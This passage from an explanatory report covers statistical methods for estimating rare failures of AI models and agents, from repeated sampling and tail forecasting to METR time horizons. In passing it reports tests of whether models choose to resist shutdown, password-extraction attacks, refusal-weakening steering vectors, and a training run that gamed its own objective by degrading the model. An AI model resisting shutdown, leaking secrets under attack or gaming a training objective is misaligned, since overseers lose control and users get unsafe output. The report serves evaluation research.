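Dividing the total number of runs by this factor gives the number of independent trials they are worth. For example, 50 tasks run 20 times each, with a correlation of 0.5, have a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, so the 1,000 runs are worth about 95 independent trials. More repetition would hardly help, because 50 tasks with this correlation can never be worth more than 50/0.5, or 100, independent trials. Running 500 tasks twice each would also take 1,000 runs but would be worth about 667 independent trials.

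A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question in two benchmarks. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. The 1,000 runs would contain as much evidence as about 148 independent trials at the lowest GAIA correlation and about 64 at the highest.

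Mustahsan and colleagues view a high correlation favorably because it means that an agent behaves consistently, but it also makes rerunning the agent a poor way to learn how it will do on new tasks. They recommend dividing a fixed number of runs among more tasks, and calculate that 100 tasks run 4 times each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks run 40 times each. Their example implies a correlation of about 0.83, which is higher than any they measured, but the reduction is still 65% at a correlation of 0.5.

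Safety failures cluster in the same way. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test that sampled three replies to each prompt. Three of the four models failed on roughly 7–11% of replies and the fourth on about 32%. If each model's failures had been spread evenly over the prompts, between 61% and 68% of the prompt–model pairs would have shown no failures, but 81.7% showed none, and several prompts produced failures all three times.

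The design effect is only a rough guide after a test without failures, because we can't estimate how much failures cluster when there are none. If the 1,000 runs on 50 tasks all passed, treating them as 95 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 3%. The cautious choice is to count only the 50 tasks, which gives about 6%.

Rerunning the test tasks is more valuable when they are the whole job. A company that will use an agent for exactly those 50 tasks, in equal proportions, doesn't need to generalize to others. Differences in difficulty between tasks then add no uncertainty to the average, and every rerun makes the estimate of that average more precise.

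### Software that must almost never fail

Safety engineers encountered the limits of testing long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system exactly at that limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running in parallel. That single failure would give only a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

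The requirement is this strict because of the scale of use. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of one failure per billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

They also ask what a period of perfect operation should lead someone to expect. Their answer uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If the observer begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and the system then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

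t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore one half. After one month without a failure, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the next eleven months will also be failure-free, even if neither the system nor its use changes. Someone with good reason to expect a reliable system could be more optimistic, but most of that optimism would come from the earlier reason rather than the month of testing.

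Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time. So a developer who retrains a model after its one failure in 10,000 runs can't delete the failure and claim 10,000 clean trials for the new version.

Butler and Finelli found one way to shorten the wait. If a system receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test, testers can fit years of use into a much shorter period. For a system with one input a day and a test that takes a tenth of a second per input, the expected wait falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They thought this would help little with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, and warned that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Many AI agents are closer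 to the system with rare inputs, but someone still has to grade their work.

Another proposed shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But this rate depends on an assumption of independence that is hard to test. Butler and Finelli show that if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

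### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than only putting an upper limit on it, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. When they wrote, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

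In a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, the software engineering researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to prove a car safe before allowing its mass use. A large fleet can gather the evidence much faster, but only by exposing the public to the risk being measured.

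That evidence now exists for some kinds of crash. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, 38 times the 7.14 million in the earlier study. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%. Waymo's figures imply about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A rate based on 3 crashes is imprecise, but the difference is still clear because the upper end of the rate's 95% interval, about 0.03 per million miles, is less than a sixth of the human rate.

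Deaths are still too rare to judge separately. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. The national fatality rate is also a poor comparison for taxis on city streets, since it includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles.

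Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each comparison, and it relies on separate safety checks before releasing a new version. The mileage is therefore strong evidence about the service's average record so far and weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Waymo's cars also drove these miles in places with little or no snow, so the total doesn't cover snowy cities.

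### Multiplying a failure rate by the number of queries

A language model can accumulate exposure much faster than a car because each reply takes seconds and costs a fraction of a cent. Broadwater's accelerated prompt stress testing takes advantage of this by projecting failures from repeated replies to the same prompts.

Broadwater tested four models, including GPT-4o, on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy violations. A shallow test sampled 3 replies per prompt, as an ordinary benchmark might. A deep test sampled 100 replies per prompt at temperature 0, where a model's word choice is least random, and fewer at two higher temperatures. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each reply was safe and coherent.

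Two of the models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored almost the same in the shallow test, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the deep test at temperature 0, Gemma failed on 19.5% of replies and GPT-OSS on 7.8%. Broadwater projects these rates to 19,504 and 7,821 failures per 100,000 queries.

The depth of the test can't explain most of the contrast, though Broadwater attributes it to depth. Sampling 3 replies instead of 100 makes an average noisier, but not systematically higher. Under the study's scoring rules, the labels from the deep test would give Gemma a score of about 0.88, not 0.978, and chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large with 270 replies. The two tests must differ in some other way, perhaps in how they were graded. The deep test does give a better estimate for each prompt, and Broadwater puts its cost at only $0.95 per model for 225 prompts with 50 replies each.

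The projected counts also depend on what counts as a failure. The 19,504 and 7,821 include harmful replies, failures to refuse clearly and gibberish. If only harmful replies count, the figures fall to 5,361 and 1,262. Excluding only gibberish makes Gemma's projected count 11 times that of GPT-OSS, instead of 2.5 times. A company worried about dangerous advice should therefore use a different rate from one worried about broken replies.

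Multiplying a failure rate by a number of queries is sound when the rate describes those queries. Broadwater's prompts come from a benchmark of risky requests, so the figure of 19,504 failures applies to 100,000 requests of that kind, in the same mix. If only one real query in 1,000 resembled them, 100,000 queries would include about 100 risky ones, and Gemma would fail on about 20 of those. Gemma might also fail on some of the other 99,900, but this test didn't measure how often.

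The model's settings also have to stay the same. GPT-OSS failed on about 8% of replies at temperature 0 but only about 3% at temperature 0.8, while the other three models changed little. Raising the temperature didn't reliably produce more failures, which casts doubt on the word "accelerated", a term Broadwater borrows from tests that use heat or vibration to make electronics fail sooner. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that software often has no identifiable stress that works this way. The evidence in this comparison came from repeated sampling.

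Errors by the judge matter more as failures become rarer. Broadwater checked a random 100 of the judge's labels by hand. Even if all 100 were right, the rule of three would allow an error rate of up to 3%, which is higher than the 1.3% rate of harmful replies measured for GPT-OSS. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies adds about 1,000 false failures to every 100,000 queries, however safe the model is.

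Correlation between replies doesn't change the expected count, but it widens the margin of error. If Gemma's 9,000 replies were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 18,700 to 20,300 failures per 100,000 queries. If replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 9,000 replies give only as much information as about 178 independent ones, and the interval for similar prompts widens to between 13,700 and 25,300. Broadwater's error bars for the temperature comparison account for this correlation by resampling whole prompts rather than single replies. Without such an interval, a projection of 19,504 failures is precise only for the 90 prompts tested.

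## Projecting rare failures from a small test to a large deployment

The intervals and bounds so far treat every reply as a pass or a fail, so a test without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. But some passes are closer to failure than others. A model that gives in to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts and a model that never gives in will both usually pass a test that makes the request once. Measuring how close each model came to failing gives some information about failures that the test hasn't produced.

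Jones and colleagues built a forecasting method on this idea. They start from a query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that one reply shows a specified behaviour. An evaluator can estimate p by sampling many replies to the same query, so if 3 replies in 1,000 contain harmful instructions, p is about 0.003. The method uses these estimates to rank queries by risk, which shows how quickly risk rises as queries become rarer. It doesn't use them as the average failure rate on new tasks, which is hard to learn by rerunning old ones.

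### From the riskiest test queries to rarer ones

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test queries that resemble future use. The developer estimates p for each query and converts it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Because it takes the logarithm twice, every score, however high, corresponds to a probability below 1. A straight line through ln p can forecast probabilities above 1, which are impossible. If p rises from 0.001 for the one-in-100 query to 0.01 for the one-in-1,000 query, that line reaches 1 at the one-in-100,000 query and 10 at the one-in-a-million query.

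The developer then keeps only the ten highest scores. The highest of 1,000 stands for roughly the one-in-1,000 query, the second highest for the one-in-500 query, and the tenth for the one-in-100 query. An ordinary least-squares fit through these ten points relates the score to S, the fraction of queries that score higher:

ln S = aψ + b

Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

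ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The last step turns this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

For example, if the one-in-100 query has p = 0.001 and the one-in-1,000 query has p = 0.01, then −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line through these two points, each further tenfold increase in rarity divides −ln p by 1.5 again.

| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Score ψ | p |
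|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.26 |

The forecast for the one-in-100,000 query is therefore about 0.13, but it is sensitive to the measurements. It would be 0.29 if the one-in-1,000 query had p = 0.02 instead of 0.01, and 0.044 if that query had p = 0.005. Using ten points makes the fitted line more stable, but all ten still come from the top 1% of a single test set.

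Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities this way. Worst-query risk is the highest p among the deployment queries, about 0.13 for 100,000 queries in the example. Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose p exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one query in 47 million has a p above 0.5. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply. If the same line also described the more common queries, 100,000 queries would produce about 7 failures on average, so the aggregate risk would be above 99% even though the worst query fails only 13% of the time.

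A test that sampled one reply to each of 1,000 such queries would find no failures about 93% of the time. By the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with as many as 300 failures in 100,000 queries. The forecast of 7 is much more specific, partly because it uses more information and partly because it rests on the assumption that the line continues beyond the test.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many independent values tends toward one of three families. In one of these, the Gumbel family, ln S falls in a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of a model's error falls roughly in a straight line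 as the logarithm of computing effort grows. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimization, so they expect a similar pattern. The case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are, because the analogy is only suggestive.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, 10 chemical and 9 biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues divided these into small test sets, mostly of 100 to 1,000 queries, and separate stand-in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each test set to forecast the highest p in its deployment and compared the forecast with the actual value. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

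In projections from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A single forecast is therefore likely to be roughly right, but it could be off by a factor of a thousand or more. Larger tests gave better forecasts. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error from a factor of about 140 to about 19.

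Jones and colleagues compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten scores. The baseline underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Underestimates matter most for safety because they can lead a developer to release a model that will fail. The gap between the methods was larger for behaviour frequency, where their method's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the baseline's was between 3.3 and 4.0. The scores of typical queries are evidently of little use for predicting those of the most dangerous ones.

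The team also tested whether unusual system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. They generated 100,000 system prompts. The average error in the worst probability was 0.05 for the line and 0.12 for the baseline. The line's advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, those in which no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5. The errors there were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline.

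Most of the misuse results describe the probability of one exact sentence containing harmful information. Researchers can calculate this in one step from the model's word probabilities, without sampling. Real harmful replies can take many forms, so the team ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and looked for a keyword that signaled harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly indicated whether the worst query's p would exceed 0.5. But sampling takes a lot of computation. A thousand queries with 500 replies each require 500,000 replies, and even then a query with p = 0.001 would usually produce at most one failure.

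None of the deployments came close to the billions of queries a popular model receives. The largest simulated deployment for aggregate risk had 500,000 queries, which the team drew with replacement from the 100,000 they had generated. Extending the line to billions is easy, but nobody has checked that it stays straight that far.

The method also assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, which would let a developer build a test set from earlier usage or a small beta test. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. Their experiments varied the number of queries but not their source.

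### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on 85,601 English user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

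The forecast was too low for all eleven models. With 44 test prompts, and at the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true worst probability was between 5 and 246 times the typical forecast. Only two models were within a factor of ten. Larger models were no more predictable as a group. The factor was 5 for the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and 246 for the one with 27 billion. This is a harsher test than the one behind the 86% figure, since 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used, and picking each model's worst deployment size makes the errors look larger. It still shows that a good record on generated queries doesn't guarantee good forecasts on real ones.

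Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into three parts. One part, rank noise, comes from chance in which queries the test samples. The highest of 1,000 scores is treated as the one-in-1,000 query, but a test might include a one-in-5,000 query or nothing rarer than one in 300. When the line is fitted to ten points placed in the usual way, this noise makes it too steep on average, which raises the forecast. This is consistent with the finding that Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only 34% of the time.

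Curvature is the error from fitting a straight line to a tail that bends. The forecast is too low if high scores are more common than the line implies, and too high if they are rarer. On the smallest Qwen3 model, with deployments ten times the size of the test, the offensive-word forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed margin.

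The most troublesome part, occupancy, arises when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that is missing from the test by chance. The fitted line then describes only the more common inputs. Suppose only one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a model comply with a forbidden request. A developer who tests a million prompts will probably not find one, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts reveal little about the rare kind, nobody can use those scores to predict these failures, however carefully they fit the line.

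Failures that depend on one odd detail are common enough to matter in practice. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, about 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The model made almost no errors with most other values. If a detail that caused as much trouble appeared in only one real query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries would miss it about 90% of the time.

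A difference between the test and deployment distributions also makes projections less accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum built a password game in which a model must keep a password secret while users try to extract it. When the test contained only the mildest type of attack and the deployment contained the others, the typical error grew from a factor of about 57 to about 5,200. They also proved that two distributions can look almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount deep enough in the tail. So checking that test queries resemble real ones overall can't show that the rarest queries match.

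### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model rather than the forecasting method. They randomly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large stand-in deployment, and use the test set to forecast the deployment's highest scores. They then train the model further to reduce the forecast's squared error. Repeating this with many random splits pushes the tail of the scores toward the line.

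A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. If the forecast is too high, training could reduce the error by raising the real risk. In one run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. To prevent this, the main version of the method blocks any training signal that would raise an input's risk score.

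With that protection, training cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60, which brought the typical error down from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, cut the squared error by less than a factor of 6. In a grid-based navigation game with rare traps, training for predictability cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better play did just as well, with a factor of 15. Predictability training did better only after a further correction to the forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

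The first attempt on the toxic WildChat prompts sharply reduced the forecast errors, but the models stopped working. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried 16 ordinary prompts on some of the trained models, they got no usable replies, mostly just asterisks. The risk scores looked excellent because a model that always begins with an asterisk never begins with an offensive word. The penalty meant to keep the models' behaviour close to the original models' applied to the wrong point in the reply.

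A gentler version, which limits how far the scores can move, left the models answering 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. It reduced the squared error on WildChat by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. The error in orders of magnitude therefore shrank by a factor of about 1.8, which is a modest gain. The projection was also short, from 250 prompts to 2,050.

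The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. Training also requires a deployment-sized collection of scored inputs that includes the rare kinds of input. In the password game, optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so about 87% of the 44-prompt tests contained none, but they appeared repeatedly in the larger sets used for training. Training could therefore teach the model to behave predictably on a rare kind of attack that the developers had already collected, but the experiments give no reason to expect the same for an attack that nobody has thought of.

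### Oversampling risky inputs and reweighting

Another way to study rare failures is to test risky queries more often than they occur in real use, then correct for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose one real query in 10,000 is of a risky type, and a model fails on 2% of those and on nothing else. Its true failure rate is 2 in a million, and an ordinary test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no risky ones. If a tester made half of the 1,000 queries risky, they could expect about 10 failures. Risky queries are 5,000 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The corrected total is 0.002 failures in 1,000 queries, or 2 in a million.

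Suppose an input x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test. (Here p(x) is how common the input is, not its elicitation probability.) Each failure in the test gets the weight p(x)/q(x), and each pass counts as zero. The average over the whole test is an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate, as long as the test can produce every input that could cause a failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability that a random input would make a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) a small language model's top prediction. The models had one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton established the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running the models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 2^16 (65,536)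 times, so plain sampling would usually find no input that produced the chosen token.

Two forms of importance sampling gave the best estimates. Both used the model's internal calculations to find input tokens that made the target output more likely, then sampled those tokens more often. Another method fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated into its tail, without looking for actual failures. It did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

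Importance sampling works only if it finds some inputs that trigger the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs the search often finds none, so the estimate is zero and the model can be mistaken for a safe one. They also found that the ranking of the other methods depends on how harmful overestimates are compared with underestimates. A method that tends to overestimate may suit an audit for catastrophic risks, but a less biased one is better where false alarms do serious harm.

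Wu and Hilton's inputs were also strings of independently chosen tokens, for which p(x) is easy to calculate. Nobody has a formula for the probability that a real user will type a particular request. This matters less when the tester holds the request fixed and oversamples risky replies, because a language model assigns a probability to every reply it could give.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that weakened its tendency to refuse. They then sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. If the two versions differ too much, a few replies with enormous weights will dominate the estimate.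 To keep the versions similar, the researchers blended the two models' word probabilities or had the unsafe version write only the opening of a reply.

Testing each request once missed most of the requests that drew a harmful answer under repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it replied once to each and always chose the most likely next token. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. Plain sampling with 500 replies would find a failure that rare only about 5% of the time.

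These estimates can supply the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues' method needs, without relying on one exact sentence. But they often shifted by several orders of magnitude when another model reworded the harmful requests in ordinary ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion, which no brute-force test could confirm, to 1.5 in 1,000, which a few thousand samples could detect. A test set with one wording per request may therefore miss the wordings most likely to elicit harmful output.

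Angell and colleagues then predicted the worst risk among unseen queries. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings into a test (30%) and a stand-in deployment (70%), and their predictions were close to the real values. The projection was easy because the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test and a random split puts versions of the same request in both.

Their method needs access to a model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and replies. It starts from random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates variations on them and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives the overall probability, so three stages that each keep one prompt in ten reach a one-in-1,000 event.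 Eshra and colleagues used the method to estimate how often prompts cause excessively long replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they describe the results as "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

Oversampling can save a lot of work when the tester knows the input distribution. In their mathematics problems, Kim and colleagues learned which values caused failures and drew them more often, which cut the number of model runs needed for the same precision by a factor of up to 156. But Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, even during an evaluation. Forecasting from near-misses avoids this risk. The risk is trivial when the failures are offensive words or wrong sums,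 but a tester who oversamples destructive actions by an agent with access to real systems needs an environment where those actions can't do any damage.

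## Projecting success from short tasks to long ones

Forecasts of rare failures project from the uses tested to a larger number of uses of about the same length. A customer who has seen an agent handle ten-minute jobs may instead want to know whether it can handle a job that takes a day. The customer can't tell from more ten-minute jobs alone, and also needs data or an assumption about how success changes with task length. The best-known data on this come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems.

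### What the 50% time horizon measures

An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR estimates that the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which publishes these estimates, explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours might take an agent half an hour.

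The version of the test METR introduced in early 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second, and the longest takes less than 30 hours. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR measures how long a task takes people by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and timing them, usually with the same instructions as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Because the contractors are new to each project, METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the code. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that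 29% of the tasks have no valid human timings. For those, METR relies on an expert's figure.

Each agent attempts every task several times, typically six or eight. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p(t) is 1/2), and β is a slope that sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

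An AI system with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time at some of them and fail every time at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, a system's attempts at a task either all passed or all failed. That share would be about 60% if repeated attempts were independent and METR's curves were right. An agent that a company uses repeatedly for one particular two-hour job is therefore more likely to succeed nearly every time or fail nearly every time than to succeed half the time.

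### How precise the estimates are

The table gives METR's estimates for a range of models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a member of METR's staff.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
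| o3 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. The other rows of the table predate the correction.

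The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because few of the test's tasks are hard enough for it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR removed the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized the group responsible for most of the drop. METR suspects that the drop is just noise from having so few tasks.

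Errors in the human timings also affect the horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried these errors through the calculation. Random error widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of the average, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizon's doubling time across model generations changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore much more robust than any one model's horizon, but a customer projecting from short jobs to long ones needs the horizon of a particular model.

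When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The warning was still there in August. METR's next update came in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

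### A constant chance of failure per minute

METR's logistic curve describes how success declines with length but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, offers a simple explanation. Suppose a task is a long series of steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, and the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its hazard rate is then constant, and its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

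S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 90% becomes 81%, and 81% becomes 66%.

Under a constant hazard, the 99% agent has the same 37% chance of completing a single task that is 100 times as long as it has of completing all 100 separate tasks. Ord in effect proposes that a long task behaves like a string of short ones that all have to succeed.

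The model fits only one number for each agent, the half-life, which determines the horizon for every success rate. The horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the half-life. The multiplier is 0.32 for 80%, about 1/7 for 90%, and about 1/70 for 99%. An agent with a half-life of an hour would therefore reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of less than a minute.

When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the 0.32 predicted by a constant hazard, given the noise in the data. Ord also compared constant-hazard curves with METR's logistic curves for six agents, and found that they fitted some agents better and others worse. He judged the overall fit about equal and preferred the constant hazard because it is simpler. He made the comparison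 by eye and called for a formal test.

People didn't fit the pattern as well. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours. Their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. People may be better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Ord points out that the result could also come from mixing strong and weak performers in the data. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the weaker ones would account for a shrinking share of the successes as tasks got longer, so the average success rate would decline more slowly than it would with a single half-life.

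### Testing the ratio on a newer model

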